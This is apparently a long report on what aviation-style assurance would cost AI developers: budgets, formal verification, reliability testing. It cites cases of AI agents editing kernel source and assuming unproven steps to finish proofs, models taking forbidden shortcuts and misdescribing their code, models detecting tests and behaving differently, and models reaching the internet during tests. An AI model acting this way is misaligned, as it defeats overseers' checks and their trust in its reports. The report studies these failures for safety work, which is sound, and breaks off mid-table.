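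Anthropic also warns in its amended filing that it may "imminently" reach the point at which its own safety policy recognises "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Rijo says this would trigger extra safety rules.

Governments spend little on AI testing by comparison. The British government began its AI safety work in 2023 with £100 million, roughly $130 million in 2025 prices, for the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute. Anthropic spends more than that in a day at its third-quarter rate.

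Staff may be a tighter limit than money. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated annual revenue per employee at roughly $14 million for Anthropic and $6.5 million for OpenAI. Those figures imply that Anthropic then had between 1,400 and 3,300 employees and OpenAI between 3,500 and 4,100, depending on which quarter's revenue is used. A group as large as the Apollo spacecraft's 500 reliability specialists would have been at least 15 per cent of Anthropic's workforce. Even at an illustrative $1 million a year each, they would cost $500 million, or 0.7 per cent of the company's annual costs at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic could easily pay them, but it would have to find them and compete with every other developer to hire them.

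### How often new models appear

The table below lists the main releases by each company since mid-2025. It leaves out most of the smaller and cheaper versions.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | | | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | |
| September 2025 | | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | | |
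| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| March to October 2026 | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5, and an earlier Claude Fable | Gemini 4 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 | |
| Average interval | 1.9 months | 1.7 months | 5.3 months |

The average interval between releases depends only on the first date, the last date and the number of releases, so the exact order of releases in mid-2026 doesn't affect it. OpenAI's nine releases have eight gaps between them over 15 months, Anthropic's ten have nine over 15 months, and Google's four have three over 16 months. Counting more of the smaller models would shorten all three average intervals, Google's the most because its list is the shortest.

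The pace of releases is uneven. OpenAI waited 97 days after GPT-5 to release GPT-5.1, but only 29 more to release GPT-5.2. The table omits GPT-6.1 Astra because OpenAI shelved it after internal safety tests, as Reuters reported in September 2026.

Many of these releases are revisions of an existing model rather than new generations. GPT-6 Astra came about a year after GPT-5, and Gemini 4 came eleven months after Gemini 3 Pro. A developer would have about a year for its most thorough checks if it could reuse most of its evidence from one revision to the next, but two months if each revision invalidated the earlier tests. Apollo 9, 10 and 11 also flew two months apart, but little changed between flights.

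### The aerospace totals beside the AI budgets

The aerospace figures are in 2025 prices and the AI figures are as reported.

| | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Outside checking of the Shuttle's flight software | One year | $7 million |
| Harpia's Level A flight-control program | Whole project | $27 million to $41 million |
| Developing and assuring the Shuttle's flight software | One year | $230 million |
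| Apollo's reliability specialists and the General Electric contract | One year | $300 million |
| Crew Dragon, NASA's price for development and test flights | Whole project | $1.6 billion |
| Starliner, the same | Whole project | $3.0 billion |
| **Anthropic's research compute** | 2025 | $4.1 billion |
| **Anthropic's total costs** | Third quarter of 2026 | $17.5 billion |
| **OpenAI's costs before share-based pay** | Third quarter of 2026 | $20.9 billion |
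| Apollo at its peak | One year | $42 billion |
| **OpenAI's compute commitment** | 2026 | about $50 billion |
| **Alphabet's capital plan** | 2026 | up to $205 billion |
| Apollo | Whole programme | $309 billion |
| **Capital plans of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta** | 2026 | up to $740 billion |

At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic spends about $190 million a day. The company would match the cost of Harpia's program, calculated at the higher hourly rate, in roughly five hours. It would match the cost of a year of Shuttle software in a little over a day, NASA's development price for Starliner in 16 days, and the cost of the whole Apollo program in more than four years.

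Most of the aerospace rows include design and construction as well as assurance, while the Apollo specialists' row leaves out most of the testing. The aerospace teams were also checking a different kind of product, so an AI developer that spent the same amount might not get the same confidence in its product. But the sums are well within the range of what AI developers already spend.

### Why a large capital budget is not free for assurance

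Most of the money behind the data centres is already committed. By November 2026 Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth $900.9 billion, nearly all for compute and related infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) reports that the company expects to incur half of that by the end of 2030. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that about $70 billion falls due within 12 months, which is 86 per cent of a year's revenue at the October rate of $81 billion. To meet these obligations Anthropic needs its revenue to keep growing, and it cannot easily redirect the money to reviewers and test engineers.

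Investors also have different reasons to fund compute and assurance. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) observes that the largest developers plan infrastructure costing far more than their current profits, and possibly more than they could raise by themselves. Investors and lenders provide such sums because they expect the compute to earn income. If a developer fails, the owner of a data centre can still rent it to someone else, whereas test records for an abandoned model have almost no resale value. A developer would therefore have to pay for most of its assurance from revenue or from investment it can spend freely. Anthropic has plenty of such investment, while OpenAI is already using outside money to cover its ordinary costs.

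Compute is a partial exception, because the same chips can train a model, serve customers or run tests. A developer can shift chips to testing without raising new money, but it gives up their other uses. Setting aside 1 per cent of Anthropic's compute would cost about $400 million a year at the third-quarter rate, more than Apollo's two groups of reliability staff cost combined. While compute is scarce, the company would also have to serve fewer customers, do less research or rent replacement capacity at the higher short-term price.

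## What would it cost to verify an AI developer's ordinary software to Level A?

Verifying one million lines of an AI developer's conventional software to Level A would cost between $160 million and $1 billion, or 0.2 to 1.4 per cent of Anthropic's annual spending at its third-quarter rate. Ten million lines would cost at least ten times as much and need thousands of engineers. The cost depends mainly on how much of the software is critical, which a developer can partly control through design. AI has recently made mathematical proof of software much cheaper, but people still have to decide what to prove.

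Conventional software is all the explicitly written instructions around the model. It includes the code that trains the model, the systems that serve it to customers, access controls, closed environments for testing models, and monitoring. Testing the model itself is a separate problem.

### Which software is critical?

AI developers have no agreed equivalent of aviation's software levels, so the levels below are illustrative.

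| Software | What a failure could do | Possible level |
|---|---|---|
| Access controls on the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up) | Let someone steal a dangerous model, with no way to get it back | A |
| Closed test environments | Let a model under test reach real computers | A |
| Monitoring and shutdown controls | Leave a model's dangerous action unnoticed or unstoppable | A or B |
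| Serving systems | Expose one customer's data to another, or cut off service | B or C |
| Training code | Produce a model that misbehaves | A to C |
| Billing and websites | Lose money or annoy customers | E |

Training code is the hardest software to assign a level. A fault in it does harm only through the model, so a low level is reasonable if later tests would reveal a badly trained model. If those tests might miss the problem, training code should have the level that matches the worst harm the model could cause.

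A developer can shrink the critical set by isolating it from everything else. Klein's *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems* describes a device that connects one terminal to either of two secret networks and must never let information pass between the networks. The device runs several copies of Linux, each about a million lines long, and its designers treat every copy as potentially hostile. They trust only a 2,000-line program that erases and restarts the connection, and the 8,700-line operating-system kernel beneath it. At $1,000 a line, verifying the trusted code would cost about $11 million, while verifying one copy of Linux would cost about $1 billion.

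*Mathematically Verified Software Kernels* (Potts, Bourquin and colleagues, 2014) estimates that a well-designed system of a million lines needs only a few tens of thousands of verified lines. A test environment that must keep a model off the internet resembles Klein's device, because engineers can state the rule simply. Isolation is less useful when customers pay for a model to browse the web, send messages and run programs. The barrier must then let some actions through, and nobody can write a short rule that separates harmful actions from harmless ones.

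Isolation also has to start at the lowest layer of the system. If access controls run on an ordinary operating system, a fault in its privileged code can defeat them, so the critical set includes much software that the AI developer did not write.

### The bill for one million and ten million lines

At the 1.6 hours per line that Harpia needed for its fly-by-wire software, a million lines would take 1.6 million hours, or some 870 person-years of 1,824 hours each. Large programs take more work per line, however, because their parts interact. Applying the exponent from Harpia's COCOMO II estimate to its actual 1,780 person-months gives:

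1,780 × (1,000,000 ÷ 170,000)^1.1107 ≈ 12,740 person-months ≈ 1,060 person-years

For ten million lines, the two methods give about 8,700 and 13,700 person-years. The higher figures apply if the software is one large program, and the lower ones are closer if it consists of many separate programs of about Harpia's size.

The table prices each line of code at $160, $400 and $1,000, excluding the extra cost of scale. It compares the resulting totals with $70 billion, four times Anthropic's costs for the third quarter of 2026.

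| Price per line | Yearly cost per engineer that this implies | One million lines | Share of $70 billion | Ten million lines | Share of $70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $160 | $180,000 | $160 million | 0.2% | $1.6 billion | 2.3% |
| $400 | $460,000 | $400 million | 0.6% | $4 billion | 5.7% |
| $1,000 | $1.15 million | $1 billion | 1.4% | $10 billion | 14% |

OpenAI spends more, so the cost would be about a sixth smaller as a share of its spending. MiniMax spent at a rate of about $420 million a year in 2025, so verifying a million lines would take 38 per cent of its yearly budget even at the lowest price. The two higher prices are more realistic for a frontier developer, because it competes for some of the best-paid engineers in the world.

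The line counts in these estimates are round numbers because developers don't publish the size of their software. The estimates also assume that every line costs the same, whether it controls a test environment or divides work among thousands of chips. Harpia's program ran on an aircraft's flight computers, so software spread across a data centre may take more hours per line. Only a third to five-sixths of the price is for assurance, so a developer that already has working code would save some of the rest, but it would have to reconstruct requirements that nobody wrote down.

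The developer would also have to find the engineers. If the work took four and a half years, as Harpia's did, a million lines of code would require 190 to 240 full-time engineers. Ten million lines would require 1,900 to 3,000, which is comparable to Anthropic's entire workforce in May 2026, about 1,400 to 3,300 people.

### Checking the software again after changes

An AI developer would also have to pay to re-verify its software as it changes. If a quarter of the critical lines change each year, and each changed line forces engineers to recheck one unchanged line at the same price, upkeep would cost half of the original bill every year. That would be $200 million a year for a million lines at $400 each, or $5 billion a year for ten million lines at $1,000 each, which is 7 per cent of Anthropic's yearly costs.

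A million lines would then need 440 to 530 engineers permanently, about twice as many as the original project. The assumption may be too low. It implies $200 per line each year at the middle price, while NASA's yearly budget for Shuttle software was about $550 per line of the main flight program. However, that budget also paid for other programs.

A developer could cut this cost by rarely changing the critical software. The developer could still release a new model every two months without rewriting the program that guards the weights. Keeping that program stable would require the kind of configuration control NASA applied to Apollo, and engineers would have to do without many improvements they wanted.

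### Proof as an alternative to testing

Engineers can also prove mathematically that a program meets its specification. Unlike tests, which cover only the inputs someone chose, a proof covers every possible input. Level A allows this approach. Umer notes that DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, covers such methods.

The best-known example is seL4, the 8,700-line kernel in Klein's device. A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart. In 2009 seL4's developers finished proving that its C code can behave only in ways its specification allows. They wrote the proof in Isabelle, a program that checks every logical step. Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics* puts the proof at 200,000 lines, or more than 20 for each line of C. The developers had found 16 bugs through testing and early use, and found another 144 while verifying the C code.

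The seL4 project took about 25 person-years. Klein attributes 12 of them to the kernel and most of the rest to tools and libraries that later projects could reuse. He puts the cost of verification at $700 a line for the whole project and less than $350 for the kernel alone. *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), a post from the seL4 team on the microkerneldude blog, puts the combined cost of design, programming and proof at under $400 a line, excluding one-off costs. A similar kernel with no assurance had cost a third to a half as much.

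The team compares this with a rule of thumb of $1,000 a line for level 6 of the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying computer security. Klein concedes that the comparison is not entirely fair, because verification is only one part of certification. The seL4 figures all come from people who worked on the kernel or planned to sell it, and the $1,000 comes from Green Hills, which makes a conventional high-assurance kernel. Both sums are also old, and would be about $540 and $1,600 in 2025 prices.

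The price per line would rise for a much larger program. According to microkerneldude, the effort grows roughly with the square of the program's size. If so, proving a million lines as a single program would take about 13,000 times as much work as seL4, or 160,000 person-years, while proving a hundred separate programs of 10,000 lines each would take about 1,600 person-years. Klein expected ordinary applications to be easier than kernels because they divide more cleanly into parts, but he considered a full proof of millions of lines infeasible at the time.

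Changes also took a lot of work. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) reports that adding one feature to seL4 took about a person-year of extra proof work, a twelfth of the effort for the original kernel. Donaldson also describes a formally verified program that Amazon Web Services runs to decide who may access what. The company's engineers reported that small edits could make unrelated proofs fail, and that this problem grew with the program until it delayed releases.

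### What AI has done to the cost of proof

Donaldson considers the frontier models of late 2025 much better at writing proofs than their predecessors. Nobody has to trust the AI model that proposes a proof, because a conventional program such as Isabelle rejects any step that doesn't follow. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) found that general coding agents can write complete proofs and get better results than systems built specially for the task.

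The most detailed cost figures come from Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*. The two MIT researchers used AI agents to verify xv6, a 6,657-line teaching kernel that was not designed to be verified. The work took 102 days, including building their method from scratch. The researchers typed 6,058 instructions, half of them 13 words or shorter, and the agents wrote most of the 1.6-million-line proof. The work also uncovered 11 bugs in xv6. If both researchers worked full time, they spent a little over half a person-year, or about one-sixteenth as much labour per line as it took to verify the seL4 kernel.

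The researchers paid less than $3,000 for AI subscriptions, plus the rent of several cloud computers, but subscriptions understate the cost of heavy use. *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026) gives the price of Claude Opus 4.6 as $5 per million tokens (fragments of text) that the model reads and $25 per million that it writes. At those prices, and assuming a 90 per cent discount on text the model had already processed, the recorded work would have cost about $104,000. Adding the researchers' time at $100 to $150 an hour brings the total to between $30 and $40 per line of the kernel. Two leading specialists would cost a company more, but the total would still be far below seL4's $540 per line.

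*Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) calls the cost of using language models for proof prohibitively high, noting that seL4 involves about 70,000 proof goals. The cost may be prohibitive for a university group, but a frontier developer runs its own models, and even $104,000 is about what Anthropic spends in 50 seconds.

Changes also took less work. The researchers updated the proof 26 times for new versions of xv6. A typical update took 35 minutes of the agents' time and two instructions. Most updates only moved code to different addresses, so they were much simpler than adding a feature to seL4. The longest update, in which the specification itself had changed, took 12 hours.

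The theorem guarantees that the kernel will never do certain wrong things, but not that it will keep working or that one program cannot leak information to another. A company whose software serves many customers on the same chips would most want the guarantee against leaks. Donaldson is working on a project called Keystone that aims to verify software of this kind. He considers such software a good candidate for verification because a model's output is an exact mathematical function of its weights and the preceding text, which gives engineers a clear specification.

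### The work that remains

Most of these savings come after the requirements are settled. Assume for illustration that requirements take a fifth of the work and that AI makes the rest sixteen times cheaper. A $400 million bill would fall to $100 million, of which $80 million would go on requirements. Even if the rest of the work were free, the bill would still be $80 million.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich's agents were good at proving a clear statement but poor at choosing the concepts to state it in. Several times, an agent produced new definitions for days without getting closer to a proof, until the researchers discarded its work and gave it a more precise goal. Near the end of the project, they learned that their theorem about surviving power failures did not show what it was meant to, because it assumed that the computer restarted each time with a fresh disk. An agent had recorded this assumption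 in a long design document that neither researcher had read in full. The proof checker had accepted the theorem because it followed from its assumptions.

AI can also help with requirements. The researchers asked an agent to prove rough specifications that they expected to fail, and where it got stuck showed them what they had overlooked. This makes requirements cheaper to improve, but someone still has to decide what the software should do. *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* (2026) lists work that certification requires besides proofs, including checking the requirements, controlling changes, qualifying the tools and reviewing the whole safety argument. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) says that AI has cut the cost of producing proofs but "has not, by itself, changed the cost of trusting them".

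### Would AI-produced evidence count as independent?

Level A requires someone other than the author to check much of the work. If one copy of an AI model writes a program and another copy writes the tests, it is unclear whether the second copy counts as someone else. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) divides independence into three parts: the checker should not share the builder's conversation or files; the builder should not be able to start, configure or stop the checker; and the checker should gain nothing from the builder's success.

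They tested the first part on three programs with 46 deliberately planted faults. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote each program and its tests, which caught 85 per cent of the faults. A second copy of the same model, starting without the builder's conversation, caught 95 per cent. GPT-5.5, a model from another company, caught 85 per cent, so using a different model added nothing here, though it may have been worse at the task. The programs were small and the builder made no mistakes of its own, so the study doesn't show whether two copies of a model would overlook the same real fault. Sion and April cite an older experiment in which separate teams of human programmers tended to fail on the same inputs.

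The software that ran the tests could not handle a common type of test and recorded 282 such tests as failures. Largely for that reason, the most thorough form of checking blocked a correct program in 14 of 15 runs.

Aviation deals with this danger through *tool qualification*. Umer explains that engineers who rely on a tool's output without checking all of it by hand must first show that the tool is dependable. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of one verification program, notes that a tool may need to be requalified after each release that changes what it can do. A developer that used its latest model to review code might have to qualify a new model every two months. Proofs largely avoid this problem, because engineers need to qualify only the proof checker, which is small and seldom changes. Tests and reviews written by AI have no such checker, so people would have to inspect them or qualify the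 model.

An AI developer has a further problem if it uses a model to verify the software that confines that same model. When a real bug kept one of Kaashoek and Zeldovich's agents from completing a proof, the agent changed the source code of the xv6 kernel. On another attempt, an agent assumed the missing step without proving it. There was no sign of bad intent. The researchers caught the first change because agents could not alter the official copy of xv6, and the second because an automatic report listed every assumption. A developer would need both controls. It would also need people to write or closely review the specification, because a proof checker cannot detect that a rule in it is too weak.

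## What would it cost to demonstrate that a model itself is reliable?

Showing through tests that a model fails less than once in a million tasks would cost $3 million to $30 million, if each test costs $1 to $10 and the model passes them all. Anthropic spends the smaller sum in a few hours. Aviation's limit of one failure in a billion would take a thousand times as many tests and cost $3 billion to $30 billion. Neither set of tests would be enough by itself, because the calculation assumes that the tests are a fair sample of real use and that somebody notices every failure.

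Cost per line has no meaning for a trained network, because the network's behaviour comes from learned numbers and the program that runs it does much the same arithmetic whatever those numbers are. Nobody wrote a requirement for any of them. Rushby explains that MC/DC testing works only if the requirements branch in essentially the same places as the code, and a network has no such branches. A reviewer could confirm that every line of the program is correct and still not know whether the model gives dangerous advice. The remaining option is to run the model many times and count the failures.

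### How many tests a claim needs

Suppose a model fails on a fraction *p* of tasks and each task is independent of the others. It will pass *n* tasks in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure probability is below *p*, testers need enough tasks that a model as bad as *p* would pass them all at most one time in twenty:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p

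The last step works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*. The same rule gives the 800 crewed flights that NASA would need to confirm a risk below 1 in 270. One failure raises the required number of tests from 3/*p* to about 4.7/*p*, and a second raises it to 6.3/*p*.

For a system that runs continuously, the calculation uses hours instead of tasks. Demonstrating a rate of one failure in a billion hours requires three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine.

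### What aviation does instead

Butler and Finelli looked for ways around this problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers running a single machine would wait 1.14 million years on average to see one failure. Using 10,000 machines would shorten the wait to 114 years, but fault-tolerant flight computers were so expensive that testers could rarely afford more than ten.

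One shortcut is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an experimental program that failed on fewer than one input in 1,000 after programmers had removed six faults. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take 340,000 years. Another shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If the versions failed independently, the chance of two failing together would be tiny. In an experiment with 27 versions and a million inputs, however, versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

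Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion using a different branch of statistics. If a tester starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for some time without failing, the tester can give only even odds that it will run as long again without failing. To give even odds of a billion failure-free hours, the tester must first observe a billion failure-free hours. Littlewood and Strigini attribute the difficulty to a lack of evidence, which better statistics cannot fix.

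Aviation's software standard therefore sets no numerical error rate for finished software. According to a version quoted by Littlewood and Strigini, none of the methods examined for estimating the chance of remaining errors was trustworthy enough to set one. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a similar refusal to give guidance on predicting reliability from data collected during development. Authorities instead accept evidence about the development process, and designers add backups and monitors so that no single failure can cause a catastrophe.

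British nuclear guidelines from the early 1990s instead capped the reliability that could be assumed for safety-critical software at one failure in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed greater reliability had to get it from separate safety equipment.

Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that software reliability can be measured in at least one meaningful case, though doing so is probably not practical in every case. Where it is possible, a developer who only follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

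### What changes when copies run in parallel

Butler and Finelli allowed one exception. Testers can demonstrate very high reliability if a system acts rarely and each test runs much faster than real time. For a system that acts once a day, with tests lasting a tenth of a second, the testing time they calculated falls from over a million years to 16 months. The exception does not apply to flight control, which handles ten or more inputs a second.

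An AI model is closer to the exception because it works on separate tasks and a developer can run many copies at once. With 10,000 copies, three million one-hour tasks would take less than two weeks. With a million copies, three billion would take about four months. Calendar time then matters less than the price of each test:

| Claimed failure probability per task | Tests without a failure | At $1 each | At $10 each |
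|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (the British nuclear limit) | 30,000 | $30,000 | $300,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | $3 million | $30 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | $3 billion | $30 billion |

The amounts in the bottom row are between 4 and 43 per cent of Anthropic's annualised third-quarter costs. The prices per test are illustrative. At the public price of Claude Opus 4.6, $1 buys 40,000 output tokens and $10 buys 400,000, excluding the charge for input. A developer testing its own model would pay less than the public price, but long tasks could still cost more than $10.

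The target should be stricter when failures do more harm and when people use the model more. A service that handled a billion tasks a day would have about 1,000 failures a day at a failure rate of one in a million, and about one a day at one in a billion. A thousand failures a day would be tolerable if they were wrong restaurant bookings, but not if they were stolen databases.

The prices also assume that the model passes. A model that failed once in 10,000 tasks would fail about 300 times in three million tests, and its developer would discover the problem long before spending the whole budget. Some current failure rates are far higher. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found that Claude Fable 5.2 took forbidden shortcuts in about 10 per cent of runs on a benchmark designed to tempt it. The next best model did so in about 30 per cent. Ordinary tasks offer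 fewer temptations, so these figures do not measure the failure rate in normal use. But a developer would have to make such behaviour much rarer before the price of a large test mattered.

### Do the tests resemble real use?

The 3/*p* rule applies only if testers draw tasks at random from those users will give the model. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a reliability figure holds only for a product in a particular environment, and that nobody knew how to convert a figure from one environment to another. A flight computer does one job, whereas people use a general-purpose model for almost anything, and their uses change as the model improves.

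The best method so far is to test the model on real conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes removing the old model's last response from a past conversation and having the new model write a replacement. OpenAI did this with about 1.3 million conversations and compared the resulting predictions with what happened after release. Predictions of how often a model would misbehave were typically off by a factor of 1.5, which is accurate enough for many decisions, but the worst were off by a factor of about ten.

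OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less often than once in 200,000 messages. That limit is five times too coarse for a claim of one in a million and 5,000 times too coarse for one in a billion. More computing power would extend the coverage, but old conversations cannot contain uses that people invent after a new model or tool appears. The method also replays only one response at a time, while some failures develop over a long task.

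Outsiders would find the claim harder to check, because users' conversations are private. When OpenAI's researchers used 100,000 publicly available conversations instead of recent private ones, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44.

### Failures that graders miss

Butler and Finelli pointed out that someone must judge every answer right or wrong, which can take longer than producing it. If a specialist charged $100 an hour and needed half an hour to check each task, grading three million tasks would cost $150 million. Grading three billion would cost $150 billion and occupy about 820,000 people full-time for a year.

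Only automatic grading is practical at that scale, and it is already possible for some purposes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which its models had reached the open internet during tests. Software scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of a connection, 160 times as many as the one-in-a-million claim would need. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts the software flagged. But the scan looked for only one kind of event, and a reliability claim has to cover every kind of failure that counts.

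Anthropic's first, narrower search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access, and one of those transcripts contained a fourth incident. A single missed failure changes the result of a test that depends on seeing no failures.

Testers can allow for random misses by running more tests. If a grader catches 80 per cent of failures, whatever their type, they need 3.75/*p* tests instead of 3/*p*. But no number of tests will reveal a type of failure that the grader never recognises. Human review does not always help. peralice looked over runs that an automatic grader had marked as cheating and at first thought the grader was wrong, because the model's account of its work seemed honest. A closer look showed that the account did not match the code.

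### Models that suspect a test

Given the same inputs, an aircraft's computer behaves the same in a laboratory as in flight. AI models, however, increasingly detect when a task looks like a test. The trend extends beyond American models. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that the Singapore laboratory Neo Research found several Chinese models that detect tests and adjust their behaviour. Testers can often tell that a model has detected a test by reading the reasoning it writes down, but such monitoring may be getting harder. The British AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in pre-release tests, several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems appear to be weakening.

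A model's suspicion that it is being tested does not distort the statistics if the model behaves the same way regardless. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's reviewers linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of their audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with between 32 and 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic gave little indication of how large the effect was, or whether it made the model look better or worse.

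Models can behave better or worse in safety tests than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was measuring changed the results substantially. A false description of what was being measured moved the results in the opposite direction from a true one.

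peralice found a change that would flatter the model. Adding one line to a task, stating that it belonged to a benchmark of "agent behaviour", cut Fable 5.2's rate of shortcuts from 34 to 7 per cent. The previous version's rate barely moved, from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice calls the work tentative, since it took only a couple of days. The two results may be compatible, because the added line hinted at what the test measured.

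If a model behaves differently in tests, three billion successes put a limit only on its failure rate in tests. Replaying past conversations as tests reduces this problem. When OpenAI's researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it labelled 5.1 per cent of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4 per cent of real ones and almost 100 per cent of traditional tests. But the most dangerous situations are rare in past conversations, so testers have to invent them, and a model is most likely to recognise invented situations as tests.

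### Deliberate attackers

Random testing measures how often a model fails for people who are not trying to make it fail. An attacker searches for a rare input that makes the model fail and then uses it repeatedly. Three billion random tests would probably reveal a weakness that affects one prompt in a billion, but they would almost certainly miss one that affects one in a trillion. An attacker working methodically might still find it.

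According to the British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the institute's testers could bypass the safeguards of every system they examined. The time they needed to find a general method had risen about fortyfold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. At $150 an hour, several hours of expert work costs an attacker around $1,000, though later models may take longer. The effort needed to break a model is a more useful measure of the risk of attack than a failure rate, and developers can increase that effort without running billions of random tests.

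### Carrying evidence over to the next version

Strictly, the count starts again with every new version. Littlewood and Strigini note that even a small correction can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit on how much harm that fault could do. A developer that releases seven models a year would spend $21 million to $210 million a year on the one-in-a-million claim, or $21 billion to $210 billion on the one-in-a-billion claim. The $210 billion figure is three times Anthropic's total annual costs.

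A developer can reasonably reply that successive models have much in common. The previous version may also have completed billions of real tasks, far more experience than any aircraft type gets, at no extra testing cost. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) already argues that experience with earlier models makes severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment unlikely in the current ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes the risk assessment for Mythos 5.2 as a "delta", or change, from the one before.

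These arguments produce verbal ratings rather than failure rates. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low" after the cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic also says its assessment is limited by the possibility that models change suddenly as they grow.

Littlewood and Strigini examined how much confidence a record of successful products can justify in the next one. If *n* products from the same process have all met a target, and nothing else is known, the next will meet it with probability (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). After ten successes that is 11/12, which leaves about an 8 per cent chance of failure. A developer usually knows more than this, but the formula also assumes that the new product is like the old ones, and there was no accepted measure of similarity. Engineers can build up trust through small improvements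 if they understand how each change affects the whole, but further training can alter parts of a model's behaviour that nobody meant to change.

OpenAI's researchers found one such case in the releases they studied, when a model began using its web browser as a calculator while presenting the calculation as a search. Data on the previous model's failures would not have predicted this, but running that model's conversations through the new one would have revealed it before release.

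Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in 2020 with two colleagues, in a paper on judging reliability when a system is replaced by a "thought-to-be-better one" (listed in City Research Online). As a simple illustration, suppose tests give 95 per cent confidence that the old model meets a target, and engineers are 90 per cent confident that the new one is at least as reliable. Confidence that the new model meets the target is then at least 85 per cent. Each further release lowers that minimum by another 10 points unless the developer adds new evidence. After seven releases, or about a year at Anthropic's pace, the minimum is only 25 per cent.

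Developers use several kinds of evidence. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), for example, combines fixed tests, monitoring, replayed conversations and deliberate attempts to expose bad behaviour. Littlewood and Strigini thought that combining different kinds of evidence could justify somewhat stronger claims, but not a claim that a system's failure rate is as low as one in a billion.

### Dividing the claim between a model and a guard

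A developer can avoid the largest test bills by requiring less reliability from the model and adding a separate guard. Suppose a model attempts a dangerous action in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks, and the guard misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 of those attempts. If the two fail independently, a dangerous action gets through less than once in ten million tasks. Demonstrating both rates separately would take 33,000 tests, or $330,000 at $10 each. Testing the combination directly would take 30 million tests and cost $300 million.

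The saving depends on the guard and the model failing independently, which Butler and Finelli warned against assuming. A guard that is also a large model may misjudge the same unusual cases as the model it monitors. Rushby's solution is a monitor simple enough that engineers can credibly argue it has no faults, because that argument doesn't depend on how the main system fails. A program that blocks every payment above a fixed limit could meet this standard, but one that has to recognise harmful advice could not. For harmful advice, the developer would still have to rely on tests of the model.

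## Could AI developers afford the time?

Releasing a model a year late would cost a developer with OpenAI's revenue roughly $4 billion to $12 billion in lost sales. That is more than most of the assurance work described in earlier sections would cost. So far OpenAI has accepted delays of weeks. A developer could fit more assurance work into a short delay by starting it during training, but some of the evidence can only be gathered once the model is finished.

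### How long testing lasts

The FAA says it usually takes three to five years to approve a changed version of an existing aircraft, and five to nine years to approve a new type. Harpia's flight software took 54 months and Crew Dragon's certification took 74. All these periods include design and construction. NASA spent six to nine months testing each finished version of the Shuttle's software and training crews on it, which is a closer match for an AI developer's final testing.

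Outside testers of AI models get much less time. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen collected the published testing periods with an AI model's help and spot-checked them. Most come from system cards, the safety reports developers publish with their models, or from METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities.

| Model | Outside tester | Time | Published in |
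|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Mostly one week | METR's report |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | System card |
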